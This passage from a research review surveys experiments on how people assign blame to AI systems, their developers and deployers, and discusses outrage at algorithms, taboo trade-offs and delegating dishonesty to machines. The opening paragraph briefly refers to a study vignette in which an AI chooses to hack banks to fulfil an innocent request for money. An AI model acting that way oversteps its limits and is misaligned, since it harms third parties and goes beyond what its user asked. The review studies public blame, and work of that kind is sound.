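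Very little of this blame is displaced. The AI's choice explains the hacking better than an innocent request for money does, and when the story included a careless developer, observers noticed. The hacking system is also very different from a risk score like COMPAS, which makes no choices. The closest case to COMPAS in the table is the AI that acts on orders, and there observers mostly blamed the person who gave the orders.

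### Machines with hobbies

Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* tested whether people blame an AI more, and others less, when it seems to have a mind. In the first of three studies, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale was associated with about four more percentage points of responsibility for the AI and three fewer for the company. This is only a correlation, and people may see a mind in an AI because they already want to blame it.

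The other two studies were experiments. In one, 163 people read about an AI that put high-status people first in line for vaccines, or one that censored important news. Some participants read a description of the AI as if it were a person. The vaccine system, for example, was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who hikes, drinks coffee and has a dog. Participants who read such descriptions blamed the AI about two-thirds of a point more on a seven-point scale. Participants in this study rated each party on a separate scale, and those who blamed the AI more did not blame the company any less.

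The company's share did fall in the last study, in which 101 people again divided 100% of the responsibility. In the scenario, a video service had shown violent clips to a three-year-old. For half the participants, the service's AI was called Tony and described as a fun-loving guitar player. Tony got a larger share of the responsibility than the nameless version, and the company got a smaller one. Both differences were about a third of a standard deviation and only just significant in Joo's one-sided tests. Neither would have been significant in the more usual two-sided test. Even with Tony, the company got more of the responsibility than the AI. There is decent evidence here that human-like traits increase the blame a machine gets, but only weak evidence that they reduce the company's.

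### The outrage deficit

People may also care less when a machine causes the harm. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies with nearly 4,000 participants for *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. Many of the studies used a fictional company, AeonTech, which hires almost no women because the first screening of applications rates women lower than men. Some participants read that a human resources specialist did the screening, and others read that an algorithm did.

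In the main test, 770 people rated their anger, outrage and disgust at the discriminatory actions. The average was 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the human. The gap was 0.42 in Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Bigman and colleagues call this gap the algorithmic outrage deficit. A first sample of 240 had shown no clear difference, so they registered a plan for a larger sample before collecting it. Five replications then found the deficit for race, age and sex discrimination, with effects from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population.

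The difference in outrage seems to come from perceived motive. Participants thought the algorithm less prejudiced than the specialist, and the difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for this. Another study, with 783 people, varied the apparent motive by changing the description of the algorithm's programmers, while the harm to the rejected women stayed the same. When the programmers worked for a firm known for its hostility to women, participants were as outraged as they were at a biased human. When the programmers came from a firm run by women that paid both sexes equally, participants were much less outraged than they were at an algorithm of unknown origin.

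An outrage deficit like this can weaken oversight feedback even if nobody blames the machine. People are more likely to go to the effort of complaining, appealing or calling a journalist when they are angry. If discrimination by software makes them less angry, the deployer will probably hear fewer complaints and may take that as a sign that the system works. Bigman and colleagues warn that discrimination could go "unnoticed and unopposed". Displaced blame leads overseers to look in the wrong place, but here they have less reason to look at all. Software can also repeat its bias on every application it scores, so there may be more cases of discrimination even if each one provokes less anger.

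Their own results only partly support that warning. In one study, 225 men judged whether AeonTech was liable in a lawsuit. Their support for liability averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had done the screening and 67 when a human had, a sizeable difference (*d* = 0.61). But the lawsuit was for intentional discrimination, which the instructions said requires prejudice. Participants who doubted that software could be prejudiced were arguably just applying the law as it had been described to them.

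Another study measured outrage at the company itself, before and after participants learned of the discrimination. At first, they were more outraged at a company that screened with an algorithm than at one that didn't (24 against 11), but the news raised their outrage at it by less. The final scores, 65 and 60, were not significantly different. A public that already dislikes hiring by algorithm may therefore end up just as angry at a company that uses it.

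Workers at five Norwegian technology firms were also slightly less outraged by an algorithm (6.2 out of 7) than by a human (6.6). The gap was larger among those who said they knew more about AI, so it doesn't come from ignorance of the technology. But these workers were about as keen for the company to apologise, audit itself and try to hire more women whether a human or an algorithm was to blame. With only 155 people, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, this result matters for oversight, because a demand for an audit is much closer to oversight feedback than a feeling of disgust is.

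It is also unclear whether the deficit would occur in value conflicts. An official who openly trades one group's interests against another's usually isn't prejudiced, so replacing the official with software might not reduce outrage much.

### The driver and the loan officer

Two sets of experiments found that people mostly blame the human. Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* tested an idea close to Elish's moral crumple zone on people with no stake in the outcome. Thirty Americans eligible for jury service read sixteen reports of accidents in which a car's AI had handed control to its human driver before the crash. They marked who was at fault on a line from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average was 12.5, and every report averaged below 28.

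The reports varied in how out of practice the driver was, how hard the situation was and how long ago the AI had handed over control. Blaming the driver is quite reasonable in the reports where the driver had been in control for half an hour or more. But in others the driver had only moments, and decades of research show that people perform badly when a machine suddenly returns control to them, because they have stopped paying attention and lost some of their skill. Participants still blamed the driver in these cases, even when Avery replaced the AI with its developers or the company that made it as the alternative to blame.

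Thirty people is a small sample, but the effect was so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. A bigger worry is that the introduction told participants the AI had proven itself in testing and on the road. Avery also had people judge a racially biased bail decision that a judge had made with an algorithm's help, and again they put most of the fault on the human. When one human handed over to another, participants split the fault equally between the two. They also tended to find a party more at fault the more capable of moral judgement they thought it was, which fits Joo's results. Avery worries about how this would affect audits. If a court's bail decisions turned out to be racially skewed, auditors who shared this tendency to blame the human might correct the judge and leave the algorithm alone.

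*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that nobody could trace to one party. In the scenarios, a two-member team at a bank processes loans, and an investigation finds that the team has done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they can repay. The team is either two humans or a human and an AI. Across four studies, 1,801 participants divided responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100.

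Participants put more responsibility on the human when the other member was an AI. The increase ranged from 7 points (*d* = 0.24) to about 13 (*d* = 0.71). The paper's summary table gives 14 for the largest increase, but the averages and the regression in its text imply 13. The effect appeared for both serious harm and a mere filing error, and even when participants imagined themselves as the human, although people usually like to shift blame away from themselves.

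The increase is relative to working with a human colleague, and participants still assigned the AI about 35% to 52% of the responsibility. In the first study, participants who imagined working with an AI took 48% of the responsibility themselves, compared with 41% for those who imagined a human colleague. One could say people were slightly less willing to pass the blame to a machine than to a colleague.

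Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. Participants saw the AI as less free to choose than a human colleague, and this perception accounted for a little under half of the effect in the one study that measured it. Perceived mind, measured in another study, accounted for none of it. That seems to conflict with Joo and Avery, but the difference in how the studies measured the two perceptions favours autonomy. Participants rated autonomy on the same kind of two-ended slider they had just used for responsibility, so anyone who tended to drag sliders towards the human would have produced a correlation between the two ratings. They rated the teammate's mind by itself, on an ordinary seven-point scale. The researchers did not preregister any of the four studies, all of which concern bank loans.

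### Whether reasons change blame

Many people hope that explainable AI will help observers find the responsible human. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested this in three studies with 1,153 participants. In the first, an AI system rejects a woman's application for a job as a software developer. The rejection comes with no explanation, one citing her lack of experience, or one citing the fact that she is a woman. In the other two, a hospital's AI classifies an emergency patient as non-critical, and the patient either gets medication eight hours later or dies. Participants separately rated how much they blamed the AI, its developer and the organisation using it.

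Simple explanations did not change how much observers blamed anyone. A discriminatory reason raised blame on the developer most, on the user somewhat less, and on the AI hardly at all. The patient's death mainly raised blame on the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that observers blamed those who had control, since developers can decide how a system reaches its decisions and a hospital can decide whether to rely on it. If so, the observers assigned blame fairly sensibly, and an overseer could learn something from which human they blamed.

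Whether participants thought a machine could be blamed at all was the best predictor of how much they blamed the AI. The experimental conditions alone accounted for about 3% of the variation in that blame, and adding participants' written reasons raised the figure to about 44%. Some of this is close to circular, because participants wrote the reasons to justify ratings they had just given. But it suggests that some of the blame in a set of complaints reflects the complainants' general views about machines and carries little information about the case.

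Participants who stressed the AI's own role in the decision blamed the developer slightly more than other participants did. This finding fits poorly with Nissenbaum's scapegoat theory.

This finding differs from that of the first study in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, where explanations reduced blame. That paper's two studies had 911 participants and concerned an app for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The results may differ because Lima and colleagues gave a one-sentence explanation of a decision about somebody else, which tells an observer little about how the system works or whether anyone could have caught its mistake. Neither result shows that explanations shift blame towards the people who chose a system's objective, because the explanations concerned single decisions.

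### Why the results clash

| Study | What the machine does | Who else can be blamed | Ratings | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and Lagnado | Picks a crime to meet an innocent request | The user, sometimes the developer | Separate | AI blamed more than its user, less than a human hacker |
| Joo | Discriminates, censors or shows violent clips | Programmer, company and others | Fixed total in two studies, separate in one | A human-like AI gets more blame, but still less than the company |
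| Bigman and colleagues | Rates women lower than men | The company, in some studies | Separate | Less outrage than at a human |
| Avery | Hands control to a human | The human, the developers or the company | One line between two parties | The human gets most of the fault |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Shares an error of unknown origin | One teammate | One line between two parties | More responsibility for the human than with a human teammate |
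| Lima and colleagues | Rejects an applicant or misjudges a patient | Developer and user | Separate | Blame spread over all three |

Part of the conflict is only verbal, because "people blame the AI more" can mean more than they blame its user or more than they would blame a human who had done the same thing. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more than its user, but less than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman and colleagues compared the algorithm with a human in the same job, so their result agrees with the role-swapped hacking stories and does not contradict the original one. Earlier experiments, such as the one on bail decisions, found similar blame for AI and human agents, so the gap between the two isn't universal.

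The machine's conduct explains a good deal more. The AI that hacks banks chooses to break an obvious norm, while the AI in Avery's cars does what it was designed to do and hands over control. Malle and colleagues' Path Model of Blame would predict more blame for the hacking AI, because observers can treat its act as intentional. Perceived autonomy also increases blame, which rose from 47 to 74 for the hacking AI when it chose the method itself. However, when Lima and colleagues told people that a hospital's system had learned its priorities without explicit rules, blame did not change, perhaps because the description barely altered how much control people thought the developer had. Observers apparently infer autonomy more readily from what a machine does in the story than from a sentence about how engineers trained it.

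The form of the question also matters, because a line between driver and AI records only how a participant divides the blame. Someone who thinks the driver deserves 60 points of blame and the AI 20 will put the mark at about 25, and so will someone who would give them 6 and 2. Anyone who thinks machines can't be blamed has to put the mark at the driver's end, even if the driver did almost nothing wrong. Avery's average of 12.5 therefore shows that people thought the driver more at fault than the AI, but not that they thought the driver very much at fault.

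Joo's studies point to the same problem, because the company lost blame only when the shares had to add up to 100%. Separate scales do not remove the problem entirely, since Carro and Lagnado found that splitting the AI in two lowered the blame on its user. But separate scales let participants blame everyone, and those in Lima and colleagues' studies largely did. Nyilasy and colleagues gave participants no way to blame the bank, though the bank had put the AI on the team and many readers of the story would want to question it.

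A fixed total suits research on verdicts, because juries often have to divide fault into shares, as the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study did. Separate scales are a better guide to complaints, because a person writing one can blame the software, the vendor and the county all at once. On those scales, blaming the machine did little or nothing to reduce the blame on the people who built it.

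### What vignettes leave out

A vignette usually tells observers who did what. Carro and Lagnado spelled out each party's contribution to avoid confusion. A family with a new school start time, or a defendant with a high risk score, sees the result and perhaps the word "algorithm", but isn't told who set the weights. If people blame machines mainly because they can't see the humans involved, experiments that describe those humans will understate displaced blame.

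The stories are also mostly about faults and wrongdoing. A bank can keep its accounts safe, and a hospital can recognise a heart attack, without anyone having to lose out. None of these experiments compared blame for the same harm after a fault and after a trade-off, so they don't provide the ratio an overseer needs. Separate experiments cover machines that make trade-offs, but they mostly measure whether people approve of the machine's choice.

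Most observers in these studies were English-speaking volunteers from online panels, judging harm to a stranger. Complaints come largely from people whom a decision has hurt, who may react differently. In the large British replication by Bigman and colleagues, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did. Among women the reduction was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. That comparison was unplanned, so it is only a hint. If it holds up, the outrage deficit would be smaller among the people most likely to complain than among the bystanders whose support they need.

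Participants also only had to move a slider, not find the right office, fill in a form or risk annoying an employer. None of the researchers counted complaints or appeals. A twelve-point gap in outrage might mean far fewer complaints or no fewer, depending on how angry people have to be before they complain.

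## Experiments on machines that trade one value against another

Psychologists studied people's anger at trade-offs well before they studied reactions to algorithms. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) asked why people are outraged when somebody openly weighs a life, a friendship or a vote against money. Their question matters for automated systems because whoever sets a system's objective has to put numbers on such trade-offs. Someone who resents the result may object to the machine, to the trade-off, or to somebody making the trade-off explicit. Replacing the software with a committee would address only the first objection.

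### Taboo trade-offs

Fiske and Tetlock distinguish four ways in which people deal with one another: sharing, deferring to authority, taking equal turns and trading at a price. People find it fairly easy to make comparisons within one of these arrangements but awkward to make them across arrangements, and they tend to get angriest when somebody puts a price on something they regard as shared. A mother who has cooked Thanksgiving dinner would be hurt if her son asked for the bill, even though he would have to pay for the meal at a restaurant.

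A taboo trade-off is an explicit comparison or transaction that violates deeply held intuitions of this kind. The comparison offends people whatever the answer, because being willing to name a price for a friendship, for example, shows that someone is a poor friend. Yet everybody makes such trade-offs without stating them. Few parents spend everything they own on their children's safety, and hardly anyone objects unless a parent states the limit in dollars.

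Concern about consequences explains only part of the anger. Fiske and Tetlock report that people objected slightly less to markets in organs and adoptions when researchers assured them that everyone involved was reasonably well off. But according to *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post about one of Tetlock's chapters, about 90% of respondents opposed such markets, and 60% still did after he had addressed their objections.

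The taboo can extend to statistics. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports experiments in which racial egalitarians were the least likely to use "forbidden base rates", figures about groups that they considered off limits, and were the angriest at people who used them. Some critics of COMPAS may feel the same way about any score that reflects unequal base rates. If so, a more accurate score would not satisfy them.

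Tetlock (2003) found that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as routine or tragic. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another. For example, a hospital that says it turned a patient away to save money invites outrage. If it says it gave the place to somebody sicker, it probably gets sympathy. Both statements may be true, because the budget fixed the number of places.

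Officials who have to make taboo trade-offs therefore have good reason to hide them. Fiske and Tetlock describe committees that allocate scarce organs out of public view, agencies that appeal vaguely to shared values, and officials who postpone decisions or pass them to someone else. In a simulation by Tetlock and Boettger, participants played drug regulators. In the hardest cases, an unreleased anti-clotting drug would save hundreds of people but kill 100 or 300 others. Participants who had to answer publicly for the decision were much keener to delay it for a year, although the researchers had told them that a safer drug would almost certainly not appear by then. They were also eager to refer it to a fictitious Agency for Cost Benefit Analysis. An algorithm could take that agency's place, as long as the public accepts that the algorithm made the decision.

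### People expect algorithms to maximise

People may object to algorithms making moral decisions partly because of how they think algorithms work. In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels argue that people expect an algorithm to pick whatever scores best on some measured outcome, and think this is a bad way to settle a moral trade-off. Dietvorst and Bartels call a trade-off moral if it could harm people or limit their resources, freedoms or rights, which makes it close to a value conflict.

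The first study measured how people expect algorithms to make decisions. Each of 707 participants read about one of seven decisions a health insurer makes, such as whom to send advertisements or whether to cover a prescribed medicine. They rated how likely an employee and an algorithm were to decide using only data and measured outcomes. The algorithm scored 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, and the gap was similar for all seven decisions.

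In Study 2, 706 people imagined that their insurer was about to hand one of these decisions from an employee to an algorithm, and said whether they would switch to another insurer. On a scale from 1 (would not switch) to 5 (would switch), the average was 1.8 for advertisements and 3.4 for prescriptions. People were more inclined to leave if they saw the decision as a moral one, and also if they thought it unacceptable to maximise when making it. But no comparison group imagined that the insurer would keep the employee, so some participants may have disliked the idea of an insurer deciding which medicines to cover, rather than the use of an algorithm.

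In Studies 3a and 3b, 201 and 405 people chose between a person and an algorithm that were described as equally accurate. The six decisions ranged from which of two groups should get shop coupons to which group a helicopter should rescue from a flood. The more participants saw a decision as a moral one, the more they leaned towards the person. In the larger study, this held even after Dietvorst and Bartels controlled for how important participants thought each decision was. Since accuracy was equal, participants were not simply afraid that the algorithm would make more mistakes.

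Study 4 comes closest to separating the machine from the way it decides. It asked 1,605 people about the prescription decision again. An employee had been promoted, and the insurer would replace him or her with either another employee or an algorithm. Half of the participants also read that the insurer would train the replacement to maximise "specific concrete measures of outcomes" by weighing only measurable costs and benefits. These are the average intentions to switch insurer, on the same scale from 1 to 5:

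| Replacement | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| New employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Training the employee to maximise raised the score by 0.56, but training the algorithm added only 0.17, presumably because people already assumed it would maximise. The gap between algorithm and employee shrank from 0.81 to 0.42. So roughly half the objection to the algorithm seems to be an objection to maximising, which people also dislike in a human. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest the rest may remain because people expect even a trained employee to consider other things, such as moral rules; plain dislike of the machine could also explain it.

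However, the training passage changed how the insurer would decide and also stated that the insurer would weigh a patient's medicine against costs, which is very nearly a textbook taboo trade-off. Participants may have objected to that statement as much as to the method. They may also have assumed that an insurer maximises its own profits. A version in which the insurer openly maximised patients' health would help to separate these objections.

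Many people who say they don't want an algorithm choosing their medicines seem to object partly to the goal it was given. An overseer who replaced the algorithm with a person applying the same cost-benefit formula would address only part of their complaint.

### Paying for a human who can bend the rules

Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people have many moral rules, that these often conflict, and that which one matters most may depend on the context. If people want a decision-maker who can adjust to the context, they should prefer a human only when the human is free to depart from a fixed rule. Two laboratory experiments in early 2020, each with 90 students, tested this prediction with real money.

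About a third of the students were deciders, and the rest were workers. The workers earned money in pairs by positioning sliders on a screen. Chance then doubled one partner's contribution, which gave the two a reason to disagree about how to divide their earnings. Each decider voted for one of six rules for dividing a pair's earnings, such as equal shares or pay according to output, and a computer drew one of these votes at random. Before starting work, and without knowing which rule the computer had drawn, workers could pay ten cents to choose who would apply it.

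In the first experiment, workers could pay for either a computer that would apply the rule automatically or a human decider who could replace the rule with another after seeing what each partner had earned. Of the 60 workers, 55% paid for the human, 18% paid for the computer, and 27% chose neither. In the second experiment, a decider who changed the rule would lose the whole fee of about ten euros. Only 14% of the 58 workers paid for the human, while 19% paid for the computer and 67% chose neither.

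Few workers cared whether a person or a computer applied the rule when neither was likely to change it. They had been willing to pay for the human's freedom to depart from it. This seems unlikely to be an objection to the machine itself or to any particular trade-off, since the workers did not know what the rule was.

Only four of the 20 deciders who could change the rule at no cost did so, and all four went back to the rule they had originally voted for. This looks more like insisting on their own idea of fairness than showing mercy to a particular worker.

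This evidence is modest, since each experiment had about 60 workers and a few euros at stake. But it suggests that some people who complain about "the algorithm" mean that nobody could make an exception for them, which Killoran and Park would class as diminished control. If so, a caseworker with real discretion would help them more than a better model or a human who only signs off on its results.

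### When the company's choice is in the open

Those workers did not know what the rule favoured. Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Fair to be Accurate?*, told participants what a company had chosen and what it had given up. In their first study, 113 people in Britain read about FloCos, a fictional company setting up an AI to screen CVs. One setting was very good at spotting suitable candidates but favoured men over equally skilled women. The other made more mistakes but gave equally skilled men and women the same chance.

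Some participants read that FloCos chose the accurate setting, and others read that it chose the fair one. Anger, contempt and disgust averaged 2.6 out of 7 among those who read about the accurate choice and 1.7 among those who read about the fair one. The second group also felt more gratitude and admiration. Another 110 people reacted much the same way when the AI helped decide whom to dismiss.

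A third study, with 261 people, specified how much accuracy the fair setting sacrificed. Everyone hired with the accurate setting had the right skills, compared with either 90% or 60% of those hired with the fair setting. Even at 60%, participants condemned the company less for choosing fairness than for choosing accuracy (1.8 against 2.3). At 90%, they also praised the fair choice clearly more than the accurate one (2.7 against 1.7), but at 60% the difference in praise was no longer significant (2.2 against 1.8).

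Every participant read about an AI and an openly stated trade-off, so neither can explain these differences. People were reacting to the value the company put first, and they readily condemned the company for an AI's objective. But the questions were about the company, so participants could not blame the AI instead.

The scenario is also an imperfect test of a value conflict. Preferring men to equally skilled women is ordinary sex discrimination, and participants might have reacted the same way to a company that gained no accuracy from it. A better test would have the company choose between two aims that most people accept, such as helping the sickest patients and helping those who would gain most from treatment.

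### The engineers behind the robot

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested whether people judge a machine differently when attention is drawn to its designers. They gave each of 1,002 American adults one of four versions of the trolley problem. In each version, four miners on a runaway train will die unless somebody diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Participants said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

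| Who or what participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman who could divert the train | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot that could divert it | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, which the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, who could program the robot to divert it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the robot much as they judged the repairman, so they had no general objection to a machine making this choice. A majority also approved of the trade-off in every version of the story. But approval was 8 to 13 percentage points lower when the story mentioned the engineers than when it described the robot alone, and three of the four comparisons were statistically significant. The drop was smaller relative to the repairman, and only one of those four comparisons was clearly significant, so the finding needs replication.

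Chen and Xie offer two explanations. The first is that programming a robot to sacrifice one person to save four makes a tragic exception into a policy, and people may dislike the policy more than the act. The second is that mentioning engineers may remind people that somebody chose to let a machine make a life-or-death decision. Participants' written reasons slightly support the second explanation. Objections that robots aren't fit to make such decisions appeared in 12.4% of answers about the programmed robot and 7.6% of answers about the unexplained one, although a language model classified the answers.

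If the result holds up, a deployer benefits from not mentioning the designers, because the same trade-off then looks more acceptable. Some people would have no complaint until they learned that engineers had planned the outcome, so this would not be a case of displaced blame.

Eighty-nine people, 9% of the sample, also said that the train should be diverted and that diverting it was impermissible. These answers fit Danaher's point that even the best available choice can leave a moral remainder, though they seem to contradict each other. An overseer could therefore get a sincere complaint from someone who would have made the same decision.

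Chen and Xie asked what was right rather than whom to blame, but they summarise earlier research on blame. Across thirteen studies, Malle and colleagues found that people hold humans and robots to similar standards in such dilemmas, yet blame humans less than robots for choosing not to act. People apparently sympathise with a person who can't bring himself to kill one miner to save four, and sympathise less with a robot that makes the same choice. This is some of the most direct evidence that a machine can get more blame than a human in a value conflict, though only for choosing not to act.

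People accepted the robot at the side rail, but the insurer's algorithm put them off. One likely reason is that the robot weighs lives against lives, which is a tragic trade-off, while the insurer weighs medicines against measurable costs, which is closer to a taboo one. Another is that the robot faces a single emergency, while the algorithm applies a policy to every customer. Research by Kneer and Viehoff, which Chen and Xie cite, also found that people want a machine to do more than maximise. When resources are scarce, people are more likely to say that an AI should put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit than to say the same of a human.

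### The same harm from a different cause

None of these experiments holds the harm fixed and varies only whether a fault or a value conflict caused it. Dietvorst and Bartels varied the decision and who would make it, Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues varied which value a company favoured, and Chen and Xie varied the agent. We therefore can't use their results to estimate the two rates that determine how informative blame is.

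A fairly cheap experiment could compare how people respond to a software fault and to a trade-off between values. Participants would read about a patient who becomes seriously ill after a hospital's software turns them down for a care programme. In the fault version, the software has misread the patient's test results. In the trade-off version, it has read everything correctly, but the hospital's managers have set the weights to favour people with a different disease. An equally sick patient gets the place in both versions, so the amount of harm is the same and only the cause differs.

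In two more versions, a committee would replace the software and either make the same mistake or apply the same priorities. If people were angrier about the trade-off than the mistake, whether the software or the committee decided, they would be objecting to the trade-off rather than to the machine. To test whether openness adds to the blame, the researchers could tell only some people in the trade-off group that the managers had written their priorities down as numbers.

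Participants would rate the software, its developer, the managers and the staff on separate scales. They would also write a complaint in their own words, since an overseer would receive complaints like these. Coders who did not know which story a participant had read would record whether the complaint blamed the software. With about 390 people per version, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 50% of complaints blamed the software in one version and 40% did in another.

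These participants would know more than most real complainants, so a second stage could give new participants only the refusal letter and the patient's file. In the fault version, the file would contain a test result that the letter misstates, which a careful reader might notice. Comparing the two stages would show whether people blame a machine for a trade-off because they don't know that somebody chose it, or still blame the machine when they know.

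## Decision-makers who shift blame to a machine: laboratory and field evidence

People who set a system's weights know the choice was theirs, but if the result is unpopular, they have a reason to let others blame the software. Hospital leaders did this when they cited a complex algorithm to explain a disputed vaccine plan. The excuse works only if the audience accepts it, and there is better evidence that decision-makers use it than that audiences believe it.

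### Delegating a mistake

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested the idea with real money. At a German university, 149 participants each spent up to five minutes on ten visual logic puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was a person for about half of them and, for the rest, an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The other participant earned a bonus only if one answer, drawn at random from the chosen set, was correct.

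The participant whose bonus was at stake could add up to four euros to the decision-maker's pay or take up to four euros away. Participants set an amount for each combination of choice and result, without knowing which one applied to them. On average, they gave the decision-maker these amounts:

| Available delegate | Answer | Decision-maker used own work | Decision-maker delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
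| Person | Correct | €2.03 | €2.09 |
| Person | Wrong | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| Machine | Correct | €2.38 | €2.70 |
| Machine | Wrong | €0.85 | €1.30 |

Decision-makers received a small reward on average even for a wrong answer, so less punishment here mostly means a larger reward. Those whose machine failed received about 44 cents more than those who had failed on their own, a difference that was just statistically significant. Those who had delegated to a person who failed received only about 10 cents more, which could easily be due to chance.

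Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment, but their data do not show that a machine does this better than a person. The machine's advantage over a human delegate was about 35 cents. Calculated from the published tests, that is roughly 1.3 standard errors, and statistical significance usually requires about two. Delegating to a machine also earned slightly more after a correct answer, so participants may just have liked that choice a little better.

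If delegating to a machine protected decision-makers from blame, they showed no clear tendency to take advantage of it. About 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to the person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which is a good reason to delegate. A wrong answer to a puzzle is also clearly a mistake, and nobody had to put one person's interests ahead of another's, so the experiment doesn't show whether a machine would protect someone who had made an unpopular trade-off.

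### Excuses for oneself

Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, asked whether people accept AI as an excuse for themselves but not for others. In their most informative study, 587 American participants each imagined that either they or a stranger called Riley had ten dollars to share with an anonymous partner and had consulted Delphi, an AI adviser on ethics. In the selfish version, the person kept eight dollars after Delphi had called that split either ethical or unethical. Participants then judged the person on scales from −50 (very bad, or a lot of blame) to 50 (very good, or a lot of praise).

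When Delphi had approved of the selfish split, participants rated themselves −12 on average and Riley −21. When Delphi had disapproved, they rated themselves lower (−18) than Riley (−13). For equal splits, they rated themselves above Riley whatever Delphi had advised. Participants seem to have shared the blame for selfish splits with Delphi, but not the credit for equal ones.

Dong and Bocian didn't measure how responsible people thought Delphi was, so they infer the shift from these ratings. They also didn't compare Delphi with a human adviser, and a friend's approval might have been just as good an excuse.

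Another of their studies came closer to a value conflict, with a driver who had put speed ahead of other people's safety. In it, 391 people imagined that they or a stranger had set a Tesla to its "Assertive" mode, which follows other cars more closely and changes lanes more often, and that the car had hit a pedestrian. Participants who imagined themselves as the driver thought the car slightly more capable of sensing and acting for itself (3.9 out of 7, against 3.5). They also judged the driver about three points less harshly, but that gap is less certain than the published statistics suggest, because the analysis appears to treat several answers from one person as if they came from different people. The nine-point gap in the Delphi study is large enough to hold up under a more cautious calculation.

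Other studies have found that people take more responsibility when they work with an AI than with human colleagues, including experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues and the research on more than 400 managers described in Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Me and the Other*. Dong and Bocian instead compared how people judge themselves with how they judge a stranger. A manager could find software a poorer excuse than a colleague and still use it more readily for her own mistakes than for anyone else's. An excuse can also remove only part of the responsibility. *My Fault, Not AI's Fault* (Du, Lins and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment with 466 participants, found that employees using generative AI held mainly themselves accountable for failures but also shared some of the accountability with others.

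### Cheating without giving the order

Someone who delegates misconduct to a machine may want the gains, protection from blame, or both. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate these motives. In its first study, 597 people privately watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to have a machine report for them, and they instructed it in one of three ways.

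About 95% of people who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who had to tell the machine exactly what to report for each roll. Among people who trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, about half chose the honest set. The last group only set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and about 15% chose full accuracy.

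The 15% figure probably exaggerates the dishonesty, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and someone choosing at random would have had about a 14% chance of picking it. But the main results also held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls.

Everyone could gain the same amount by cheating, so greed alone can't explain why some groups cheated more than others. The groups differed in how explicitly they had to ask for a lie. Köbis and colleagues argue that people dislike seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest, and that giving a vague instruction helps them avoid both. No victim or judge could punish the participants, so self-image probably mattered more than the threat of public blame.

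In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half delegated with every kind of instruction, although the researchers had expected more to do so when the instructions could be vague. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine, and there was no clear sign that they asked the machine to cheat more often than the human. Participants seem to have been attracted more by the chance to be vague than by the machine itself.

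In the experiment by Feier and colleagues, participants could be punished but had nothing to gain by cheating, and they did not clearly prefer the machine. Köbis and colleagues let participants profit from cheating without punishment, and dishonesty rose steeply. This suggests that people more readily use machines to do things they would feel bad about doing openly than to escape a penalty. The tasks were very different, so the comparison is loose. A better experiment would vary both the gain and the punishment.

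A simple way to set a machine's objective is a dial that trades accuracy against profit. A manager who turns it towards profit can later say truthfully that nobody told the machine to lie. If customers then blame the machine, they are blaming it for lies that the manager's setting explains.

### The judge who follows the algorithm

The excuses decision-makers make to themselves matter less if the public rejects them. Legal scholars have worried that judges can hide behind an algorithm's advice, and that a judge who overrides it risks extra blame if something goes wrong. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested both worries in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, using two survey experiments whose hypotheses they registered in advance.

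In every version of the story, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. Some respondents read that the judge had decided alone, and others that the judge had followed or overridden advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

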